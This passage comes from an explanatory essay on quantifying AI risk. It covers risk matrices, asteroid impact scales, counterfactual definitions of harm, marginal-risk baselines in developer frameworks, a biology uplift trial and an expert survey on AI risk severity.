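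This is a reasonable point about workshops, where people who know the system can overrule a silly rating, but it is less convincing when the rating goes to someone who wasn't there. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel couldn't find any published study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. Such a study would need to compare the decisions of teams that use a matrix with those of teams that don't.

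A matrix can avoid some of the errors if every band on both axes spans a factor of ten. The level numbers are then logarithms, so adding the likelihood level to the severity level is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity, and the sum can serve as the risk level. Each cell still covers a hundredfold range of expected harm, so neighbouring risk levels overlap. But risks at least two levels apart are always in the right order, whereas on the HSL matrix they must be at least four levels apart.

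Tenfold bands from one death to the whole human population would need ten severity levels, and assessors might struggle to choose between them. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, advises designers to use no more levels than people can tell apart, but enough to keep a large share of scenarios from getting the same rating. These two aims conflict when the estimates are poor and the possible harms range from one death to billions.

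The HSL matrix meets Cox's minimum condition, since any level 9 scenario has far more expected deaths than any level 0 one. Cox's rule against red cells in the bottom row and left column depends on bands that go down to zero, so it doesn't apply directly to the HSL, whose lowest severity level begins at one death. Designers who use logarithmic bands can therefore choose from more colourings than the single one Cox derived for small matrices.

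Another reply is that matrices are for screening risks, and an analyst then studies the important ones properly. Cox recommended caution and clear explanations of the judgments behind a matrix, which is compatible with this use. An assessor who has found a level 7 scenario on the HSL matrix can set aside a single level 3 scenario without discarding a larger risk. Setting aside a level 4 scenario could discard a larger risk, and so could setting aside hundreds of small scenarios without adding them up.

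### The Torino scale for asteroids

The Torino scale, which astronomers adopted in 1999, combines likelihood and severity in one number. It rates the danger from an asteroid or comet over the next hundred years from 0 to 10, based on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. Energy stands in for severity, so the rating doesn't depend on whether the object would hit an ocean or a city.

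| Torino level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No real danger: the chance of a collision is close to zero, or the object is too small to do damage |
| 1 | A routine discovery with a very small chance of collision |
| 2–4 | An object that deserves astronomers' attention |
| 5–7 | A threatening but uncertain collision |
| 8–10 | A certain collision, with local (8), regional (9) or global (10) destruction |

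This scale also has rank reversals if the aim is to track expected harm. A collision that is certain and would destroy a small area is at level 8, even if the area is empty ocean. A large object that might cause a global catastrophe can't go above level 7 until the collision is certain, although even a 10% chance of a global catastrophe means far more expected deaths than a local impact. The order makes sense for public announcements, because governments need to evacuate people once an impact is certain, while an uncertain one calls for better observations.

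Asteroid ratings also change quickly. In December 2004 Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres across, reached level 4, the highest rating any asteroid has received so far, when astronomers put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2029 at nearly 3%. Further observations ruled out that collision. Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in early 2025, with about a 3% chance of impact, and returned to level 0 within weeks.

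Astronomers can revise the ratings like this because they can measure an orbit and calculate where it leads. An AI assessor can test what a model is able to do, but can't tell from testing how many people will try to misuse it. Astronomers can also use craters and surveys of the sky to estimate roughly how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth, whereas the AI assessor can't count past cases.

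Specialists use these frequencies in a different measure, the Palermo scale:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [*P* ÷ (*f* × *T*)].

*P* is the probability of the collision, *T* is the number of years until it might occur and *f* is the number of collisions of at least that energy in an average year. A Palermo value of 0 means that the object poses as much risk as the background does over the same period, and a value of −2 means that it poses a hundredth as much. The scale has no bands, so a tiny change in an estimate can't make the value jump. It would be hard to copy for AI catastrophes, because nobody knows the equivalent of *f*.

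### Estimating expected harm directly

An analyst can do without risk levels and estimate the expected harm itself. For cyberattacks, a simple model multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each launch 20 AI-assisted attacks a year, 2% of attacks succeed, and each success costs $5 million. That makes 1,000 attacks and 20 successes a year, for an annual loss of $100 million. Analysts can compare this figure with the cost of a safeguard or add it to the losses from other scenarios, which they can't do with a rating like "level 5". Critics can also dispute each of the four numbers separately.

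An analyst can use the same model to estimate how uncertain the answer is. Suppose that $100 million is the median estimate, and that the analyst is 90% sure that each of the four numbers is within a factor of three of the truth. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the loss runs from about $11 million to $900 million. The expected loss is about $240 million, because the loss can exceed the median by much more than it can fall short. An analyst who only multiplied the four best guesses would understate the expected loss by more than half.

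SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has built larger models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine of them. Each divides a type of cyberattack into steps and estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage. Human experts and simulated experts (language models acting as experts) estimate these factors from AI systems' scores on cybersecurity tests. A computer then draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times to produce a range for the total risk.

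Much of the evidence in such a risk model is still expert judgment. A test score shows whether an AI model can solve a set of hacking problems, but experts have to guess how much that ability would help a criminal group get past a real company's defences. Using language models to imitate experts makes the estimates cheaper, but the simulated experts may all make the same mistakes, in which case adding more of them hardly improves the estimates. Risk models are therefore most useful where they can be checked against outside data, such as insurance claims or police reports.

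*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* also recommends replacing matrices with quantitative methods. Its tool, RISKEE, uses attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker could take to a goal. Unlike a list of separate scenarios, an attack tree can show where several routes depend on the same step, so that one safeguard can block them all. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a similar approach for related AI scenarios, using networks of linked probabilities.

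Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart and that their framework's estimates may not be perfectly reproducible, but they argue that a rough order of magnitude is still more useful than calling a disaster "plausible". In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They advise assessors to map the likelihood of intolerable outcomes to levels of severity and supplement the numbers with qualitative assessment.

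If experts put the chance that an AI-designed pathogen kills 10 million people at between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 50, the expected deaths range from 200 to 200,000, and the scenario could be at level 6, 7 or 8 on the HSL matrix. If an assessor reports the whole range instead of only level 7, decision-makers can see the disagreement and consider whether to get a better estimate of the probability before choosing a safeguard.

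## Measuring harm against what would have happened otherwise

If 1,000 patients a year die in hospitals that use an AI system, the system may have caused some of these deaths, prevented many others or made no difference. To tell these cases apart, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the system. Under the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, an act harms someone if they are worse off than they would have been without it.

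*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a formula. It compares an action with a "default action", which need not be doing nothing. When measuring the harm of a medicine, the natural default is a placebo. For a doctor's negligent decision, it is what a competent doctor would have done.

### The formula

Once the outcome is known, the harm caused by an action is

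h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)},

where the sum covers every possible outcome y\*. The symbols have the following meanings:

- *a* is the action taken, and *ā* is the default action.
- *x* is the context, such as a patient's medical history, which the action cannot change.
- *y* is the outcome that occurred.
- Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced, and *y\** is one of its possible values.
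- P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) is the probability of that alternative outcome, given everything that actually happened.
- *U* is utility, a number for how good a result is for the person affected.

The "max" term counts only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default. To find the expected harm before acting, the analyst averages over the outcomes that the action might have:

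E[h | a, x] = Σ P(y | a, x) × h(a, x, y).

Benefit is calculated with the mirror-image formula. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the change in expected utility, so expected utility can rise even when there is a good deal of expected harm.

Because the formula subtracts one utility from another, the numbers of severity levels can't serve as utilities.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

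Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive.

The two treatments nevertheless affect different people. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients, assuming the allergy is unrelated to a patient's natural resistance to the disease.

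| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would survive | Survives | 500 | 400 |
| Would die | Survives | 300 | 400 |
| Would die | Dies | 200 | 100 |
| Would survive | Dies | 0 | 100 |

If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected harm is the share of patients in the last row, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so the net benefit is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

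A decision-maker who shares this preference can subtract an extra penalty for harm, λ × h, from the utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. The penalty can also matter in practice. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one would cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's average effect by only 2%.

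### Why outcome totals are not enough

Survival rates from a clinical trial can't distinguish the two treatments, however many patients take part. Without treatment 50% of patients die, and with either treatment 20% die, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The patients who die after treatment might all have died anyway, or might all have survived without it, so the expected harm of each treatment could be anything from 0 to 20%.

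To narrow this range, an analyst needs a causal model, which describes how the treatment and the patient's characteristics produce the outcome. Treatment 1 either cures the patient or has no effect, so it can't kill anyone who would have lived. For treatment 2, the 10% figure depends on the assumption about allergies. The harm would be 20% if only patients with natural resistance had the allergy, and zero if only patients without resistance had it. When there is no trustworthy model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit of the range, which errs on the side of avoiding harm.

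This is also a problem for training AI systems. Richens and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment, even if the system is retrained in the new environment. Observers also can't easily check whether a system takes harm into account. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that a system's behaviour alone does not reveal how harmful it believes its decisions to be.

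### Preemption

The counterfactual account has trouble with cases where something else would have caused the same damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, shortly before a rebel group would have killed everyone there. The refugees are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing, so the account implies that the drone didn't harm them. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one cause acts before another can.

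Beckers and colleagues answer with a more refined test of causation, in which an analyst can hold some of the actual facts fixed when asking what would have happened without the bombing. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them, so the bombing caused their deaths.

On this definition, an act harms someone if it meets two conditions:

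1. The person's outcome is worse than a default level of utility.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

For harm to count as "strict harm", the alternative must also not have led to something even worse. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, and its driver needs ten seconds to take control. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him, although hitting the vehicle would have injured him much more severely. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed the driver but didn't strictly harm him. The driver might reply that the car could have alerted him at once and that he would have steered around the vehicle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. This disagreement is about which options should be considered, and the definition doesn't settle it.

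Holding facts fixed can also overcount harm. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and a second sniper shoots the soldier because the officer doesn't try. If the analyst holds fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore harmed the soldier by Beckers and colleagues' definition, even though the soldier would have died either way.

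Richens and colleagues instead let the analyst choose which causal paths to include. In the drone case, the analyst would count the direct effect of the bomb and ignore its effect on what the rebels did. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives analysts too much freedom to get the result they want, because no rule determines which paths to choose.

Part of the dispute disappears if the two accounts serve different purposes. An investigator who wants to know what killed the refugees should record the drone, even though the rebels would have killed them soon afterward. A commander who wants to know how many lives a better targeting system would save needs the simple comparison, which gives an answer of zero in this case.

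### Omission

The counterfactual account also treats every missed opportunity to help as a harm. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been with the gift. Most people would say Batman failed to benefit Robin, not that he harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues use the default utility to solve this problem. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is to have none, and he is no worse off than that. A waiter who gets no tip is in the same causal position, but in the United States he normally receives tips and depends on them. His default there includes a tip, so the customer harms him. In a country where people don't expect to tip, the same customer does no harm.

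Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by choosing a default action. If Robin had already paid a shop for the clubs, the shop's default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. Both solutions leave the main decision, what to use as the default, to the analyst. A company could set a low default in its own favor, so that an AI system's poor medical advice would count as failing to help rather than as harm.

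The choice of default can greatly change the amount of harm measured. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) recalculates the harm from the two treatments, using a cured patient as the default and counting every available treatment as an alternative. Treatment 2 causes the deaths of all the patients who die under it, or 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have survived under treatment 2. If the effects of the two treatments are independent, these are 80% of the 20% who die, or 16% of all patients.

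| Share of patients harmed | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no treatment (Richens and colleagues) | 0% | 10% |
| Compared with all the options (Beckers and colleagues) | 16% | 20% |

Treatment 1 is less harmful by either count, but harmless by only one. Beckers and colleagues point out that if "no treatment" is the default, a hospital that refuses to treat anyone harms nobody. That is a fair objection to judging the hospital by harm alone, but Richens and colleagues also count benefits, and they would use treatment 1 as the default for a doctor with a duty to provide it.

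### Adding up harm to different people

To compare policies or AI systems, analysts usually add up the harm to everyone affected. Beckers and colleagues warn that this assumes a unit of harm to one person is equivalent to a unit of harm to another. Suppose an AI billing system overcharges 1,000 customers by $200 each. The total is $200,000 whoever they are, but losing $200 might be a minor annoyance to one customer and cost another a month's food.

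Even if the units are comparable, the total doesn't show who is harmed, as in the Dutch benefits scandal. Beckers and colleagues note that people would feel differently about a policy that harms 1,000 people from one poor minority than about one that harms 1,000 people at random.

Their solution is to list in advance the groups that a policy should not single out. The analyst adds up the individual harms, then adds a penalty if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population's average by more than a set amount. This makes the concern for fairness explicit, but the penalty is the same whether a group is just over the limit or far beyond it. The method also doesn't protect groups left off the list. An analyst could avoid both problems by reporting the harm to each group separately, although someone would still have to weigh the results.

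### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an AI system is the risk it adds to what exists without it. It applies the counterfactual comparison to a whole society:

marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm under the baseline.

Marginal risk is a difference between totals, so it can hide harm in the same way as the survival rates. Suppose an AI system that finds software flaws helps criminals break into 200 firms and helps 200 other firms block attacks that would have succeeded. If the losses it causes equal the losses it prevents, the marginal risk is zero, even though 200 firms are worse off because of the system.

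The result also depends on the baseline, for which there are three common choices:

- **No AI.** People work without any AI system.
- **Existing tools.** People can use what is already available apart from general-purpose models, such as search engines, textbooks and specialised software.
- **Rival models already released.** People can also use other companies' general-purpose models.

The invented figures below show how much these can differ. Criminals carry out 100 successful attacks on hospitals a year without AI, and 120 with existing AI tools. Four companies then release models one after another.

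| Model released | Attacks per year afterwards | Added to no AI | Added to existing tools | Added to rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 170 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| C | 215 | 115 | 95 | 15 |
| D | 220 | 120 | 100 | 5 |

Measured against rival models already available, the harm added by each new model falls from 50 attacks to 5 with successive releases, while the total rises from 120 attacks a year to 220. The last company can truthfully claim that its model adds almost nothing, because its baseline includes the earlier releases.

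Company D's figure correctly measures how many attacks the company would prevent by withholding its own model. But a government that could set rules for all four companies should use one of the fixed baselines, because it needs to know what would happen if none of them released a dangerous model, or if all of them added better safeguards.

Rival models also raise the same problem as the ten news feeds that mislead the public together. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, each model has a marginal risk of zero, even if the two together make 50 more attacks possible. With Beckers and colleagues' approach, an analyst can still identify which model contributed to a particular attack by holding fixed the fact that the criminals didn't use the other one.

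Using rival models as the baseline also assumes that a release won't change what rivals do. One company's release may prompt another to release sooner, and the comparison should include this indirect effect. The baseline can also fall, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards, though nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Baselines in company frameworks

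Companies have used both fixed and moving baselines, sometimes in the same document. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 used the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline for biological and chemical weapons. A model reached the "high" level if, compared with those tools, it gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Because the baseline was fixed, a rival's release in 2025 couldn't make OpenAI's next model look safer.

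But the framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but the standard it has to beat falls whenever the least careful company lowers its own.

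A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because Anthropic would then add only a small amount of extra risk. Company D could make the same argument about its five attacks.

A developer can make such claims easier to judge by publishing two estimates of marginal risk, one measured against a fixed baseline and the other against rival models. Readers could then see whether a small marginal risk means that the model is safe or that the world has already become more dangerous.

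### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

The most direct way to measure what an AI system adds is to give it to some people and not to others. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups, one that could use language models and one that had only the internet, representing the baseline of existing tools. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled producing a virus from genetic material.

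Four people (5.2%) in the group with language models completed the whole workflow, compared with five (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. At the upper end, AI help would have roughly doubled the completion rate.

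The group with language models succeeded more often in four of the five tasks, which is some sign of a benefit. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The study tested models from mid-2025, and newer models may help novices more.

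Randomisation makes the two groups comparable on average, so the trial can estimate the average effect without a causal model. But the completion rates can't show whether AI misled some novices who would have succeeded without it while helping others who would have failed. The survival rates of the two treatments have the same limitation.

### From task completion to severity

The trial's completion rate is mainly evidence about the likelihood of harm, because it estimates how often people can complete one of the steps that lead to it. Finishing a laboratory task doesn't itself injure anyone. Severity would depend on whether someone used the result to attack people, how far the disease spread, how deadly it was, and how well doctors and governments responded. The trial measured none of these, so its completion rate can't be used as a severity score.

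Suppose a laboratory study finds that AI help raises a novice's chance of completing the work from 5% to 7%. Suppose also that ten people with harmful intentions try each year, and that 1% of those who succeed go on to carry out an attack. AI then adds 0.002 attacks a year. The same laboratory result would mean two more expected deaths a year if an average attack killed 1,000 people, and 2,000 more if it killed a million.

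AI could also change the severity of an attack, for instance by helping someone make a more contagious virus. A trial that records only whether participants finish a fixed set of tasks can't detect this effect. To measure it, an assessor would have to estimate how likely each severity level is with and without the AI system.

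## Comparing two futures on a five-level scale

An assessor can compare two possible futures by estimating how likely each severity level is in each. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to do this for 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. In one future, "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new mitigations for AI. In the other, "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI's risks.

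Both futures contain AI, so comparing them can't show what AI itself adds. Vasco Grilo asked in a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026) whether AI had increased these risks or merely become associated with them.

### How the survey worked

The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. Each expert rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

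For each risk, MIT FutureTech asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur", and the experts divided 100 points among the levels, separately for each future. The first round took place in September 2025, and the experts could revise their answers in October and November. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the 272 experts.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains how the team turned these points into a mean severity. Each level's number is weighted by its probability. If a risk has a 10% chance of level 1, 20% of level 2, 30% of level 3, 25% of level 4 and 15% of level 5, its mean is

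0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.15.

### What the experts expected

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The table shows the five with the highest mean severity.

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
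| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

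Mean severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, with a median fall of 0.44, and every fall was statistically significant. This shows that the experts agreed about the direction, but it isn't evidence that the extra safety efforts would work. The agreement is unsurprising, since the same people rated both futures and one of them included those efforts by definition.

The chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. That was more than half of the original chance for competitive dynamics but less than half for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the riskiest areas may have had the largest falls because mitigations work better there, because some are already under way, or because a high number has more room to fall. Their design can't separate these explanations.

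The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Mean severity doesn't include these ratings, so two futures could have the same mean even if the harm falls on the developers' own shareholders in one and on the public in the other.

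### How far to trust the estimates

An average chance of 21.5% could mean that every expert gave roughly that figure, or that about a fifth of them were certain of catastrophe and the rest ruled it out. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, wrongly describes the figure as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". Experts spread points across the levels instead of choosing one. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about how much probability to put on catastrophe, and the average doesn't show this disagreement.

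The experts may also have understood the levels differently, because it is unclear over what period losses should be counted. One expert wrote that pragmatic mitigations would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, which is catastrophic on the scale's financial anchor, but the loss for a single year falls in the gap between levels 4 and 5. Two experts with the same forecast could give different answers depending on whether they added up the years.

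The phrase "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" is also vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because a more specific one, such as a percentage of GDP, might have anchored experts on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. One expert might have pictured mandatory testing of new models and another only better spam filters, so the fall in severity can't be attributed to any particular policy.

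The survey's probabilities are much higher than those from forecasting tournaments, where participants estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution against a direct comparison, because one such tournament defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, rather than the survey's one million. The participants also differed. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. It is unclear from these figures how much of the gap each difference explains.

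Saeri and colleagues say the survey agrees with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but the forecasting question they cite is about an AI disaster that kills 1,000 people or costs $200 billion. Its death threshold is a thousand times lower than the survey's and its financial threshold is twice as high, so agreement between the survey and the platforms would only weakly support either.

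Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one total as if they were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. Treating them as independent, with exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe each, would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe. The categories also overlap. An AI-assisted biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so adding the two would count some disasters twice.

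According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". The paper supports this with two sets of guidelines, both from American agencies that manage dams. The survey's 10% differs from a dam's failure probability, which engineers can base partly on the history of other dams. The 10% is an average of beliefs about a level that includes a $100 billion loss in which nobody dies. It may still justify strong precautions.

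The welfare of AI systems, one of the 24 risks, barely fits the scale. None of the ten harm categories covers harm to an AI system, so experts were instructed to adapt the category for human and civil rights. Several found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the risk's low ratings don't show that experts consider it unimportant.

### Why a change in the mean has no fixed size

Even if all these estimates were exactly right, we could not tell from a fall of 0.44 in mean severity how much harm the mitigations prevent. Suppose that harms at levels 1 and 2 kill nobody, a harm at level 3 kills 10 people, one at level 4 kills 10,000 and one at level 5 kills 10 million. These death tolls are invented but fit the MIT scale's anchors. The mean could fall by 0.44 in any of the following ways.

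| Change in the probabilities | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| 44 percentage points move from level 2 to level 1 | 0 |
| 44 points move from level 3 to level 2 | 4.4 |
| 44 points move from level 4 to level 3 | About 4,400 |
| 11 points move from level 5 to level 1 | 1.1 million |

A policymaker who ranked mitigations by how much they lowered the mean would treat all four as equally good.

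The mean can also barely change when the benefit is enormous. The experts thought that mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 9.5 points. If all 9.5 points moved from level 5 to level 4, the mean would fall by less than 0.1, but on the assumed death tolls there would be about 950,000 fewer expected deaths. (The real figure could be much smaller, since some catastrophes on this scale are financial.)

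Users of the MIT chart can also view the chance of any one severity level, or the full distribution, instead of the mean. Either is a safer basis for comparing mitigations.

### A lower mean with more deaths

Because the steps between levels are unequal, the more dangerous future can even have the better mean score. Suppose in future A many groups can use AI to carry out attacks, and there is an even chance of a serious one. In future B a single government controls all advanced AI and stops nearly every attack, but might use its power to start a devastating war.

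| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of level 2 (no deaths) | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of level 4 (10,000 deaths) | 50% | 0% |
| Chance of level 5 (10 million deaths) | 0% | 10% |
| Mean severity | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Expected deaths | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

Future B has the lower mean level but 200 times as many expected deaths. It ranks as better on the mean because averaging the level numbers counts the step from level 4 to level 5 as half the size of the step from level 2 to level 4. On the assumed death tolls, the step from level 4 to level 5 is almost a thousand times as large as the step from level 2 to level 4.

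Changing the death tolls can reverse the result without moving either disaster from its level in the table. If the attack in future A killed 900,000 people and the war in future B killed 1.1 million, the expected deaths would be 450,000 in A and 110,000 in B. Determining which future has more expected deaths therefore requires estimates of the death tolls, not only their levels.

A person could also prefer B for reasons other than the mean, such as its 90% chance that nobody dies. That preference depends on how they weigh a probable disaster against an unlikely but much larger one, and they would have to justify that weighting separately.

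### When one future is milder on any values

Sometimes an analyst can rank two futures without deciding how bad each level is. Let S_X and S_Y be the severity levels that occur in futures X and Y. X *stochastically dominates* Y if

P(S_X ≥ k) ≤ P(S_Y ≥ k) for every level k,

and the inequality is strict for at least one level. In words, X is never more likely than Y to reach or exceed a given level, and at some level it is less likely to. Since higher levels are worse, X is the milder future.

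To see why the values don't matter, let v(k) be the badness of level k, in whatever unit the analyst likes. The expected badness of a future is

E[v(S)] = v(1) + Σ [v(k) − v(k − 1)] × P(S ≥ k),

where the sum runs from level 2 to level 5. The formula starts with the badness of level 1 and adds the extra badness of each further step, multiplied by the chance of getting that far. If badness rises with every level, each of these steps is positive. Lowering any of the probabilities P(S ≥ k) then lowers the total, and if none of them rises, no choice of increasing values can make the total go up.

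When the levels are scored 1 to 5, each step up the scale adds 1, so mean severity is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities of reaching at least level 2, 3, 4 and 5. Calculating expected deaths gives these probabilities very different weights.

| Chance of reaching at least | Future A | Future B | Weight in the mean | Weight in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
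| Level 3 | 50% | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Level 4 | 50% | 10% | 1 | 9,990 |
| Level 5 | 0% | 10% | 1 | 9,990,000 |

Neither future dominates the other, because B is less likely to reach levels 3 and 4 but more likely to reach level 5. In such cases, an analyst can make either future look worse by choosing severity values that rise with each level and rise steeply enough at the levels that future is more likely to reach.

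The test gives no verdict here, but it does identify what people would have to disagree about. B is worse than A if

0.1 × [v(5) − v(4)] > 0.4 × [v(4) − v(2)],

which means that the step from level 4 to level 5 is more than four times as bad as the step from level 2 to level 4. People who disagree about the two futures can argue about that number directly. With 10,000 deaths at level 4 and 10 million at level 5, the ratio is 999, so even a large error in either death toll would leave B worse.

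Dominance, like the mean, assumes that a given level is equally bad in both futures. Suppose future X has a 10% chance of a level 4 disaster and future Y a 20% chance, with no harm otherwise. X dominates Y. But if the disaster would kill 900,000 people in X and 200 in Y, X has 90,000 expected deaths and Y has 40. Analysts should therefore check that the disasters are similar before relying on the test, especially when the levels are as wide as these.

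### Testing the survey's results

The test works on the survey even without each risk's full distribution. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both have a mean of 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe is 4.9 percentage points higher for dangerous capabilities. The mean is 1 plus the probabilities of reaching levels 2, 3, 4 and 5, so competitive dynamics must make up those 4.9 points across levels 2 to 4. Its probability must therefore be higher for at least one of those levels, so neither risk dominates the other.

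False information has a published mean 0.05 lower than that of dangerous capabilities, and its chance of catastrophe is 8.7 percentage points lower. That difference at level 5 would by itself lower the mean by 0.087. Because the mean is only 0.05 lower, false information must be more likely to reach at least one of the lower levels. This is consistent with a risk that causes frequent harm but is less likely to kill a million people.

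The same calculation works for other pairs. The five risks in the table form ten pairs, and in seven of them neither risk dominates, even after allowing for rounding. The published figures don't show whether one risk dominates in the other three. Any overall ranking of these five risks therefore depends partly on how much worse each level is than the one below. The probabilities are also uncertain, and the groups of experts who rated each risk only partly overlapped, so another survey might find that one risk does dominate in some of the seven pairs.

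Dominance is much more likely between the two futures for a single risk, because mitigations should make harm less likely at every level. For dangerous capabilities, the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points, which lowered the mean by about 0.1. The mean fell by at least 0.36 overall, so the chances of reaching levels 2, 3 and 4 must have fallen by at least 26 points in total. That fits dominance but doesn't prove it, since the chance of reaching one of those levels could still have risen slightly. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone can check each level separately.

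One expert's written explanation allows a more complete test. For unfair discrimination, this expert gave a 70% chance of level 3 and a 30% chance of level 4 under business as usual, and 60% and 20% with mitigations. The results below assume that the remaining 20 points went to levels 1 and 2, which seems likely.

| Chance of reaching at least | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
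| Level 2 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Level 3 | 100% | 80% |
| Level 4 | 30% | 20% |
| Level 5 | 0% | 0% |

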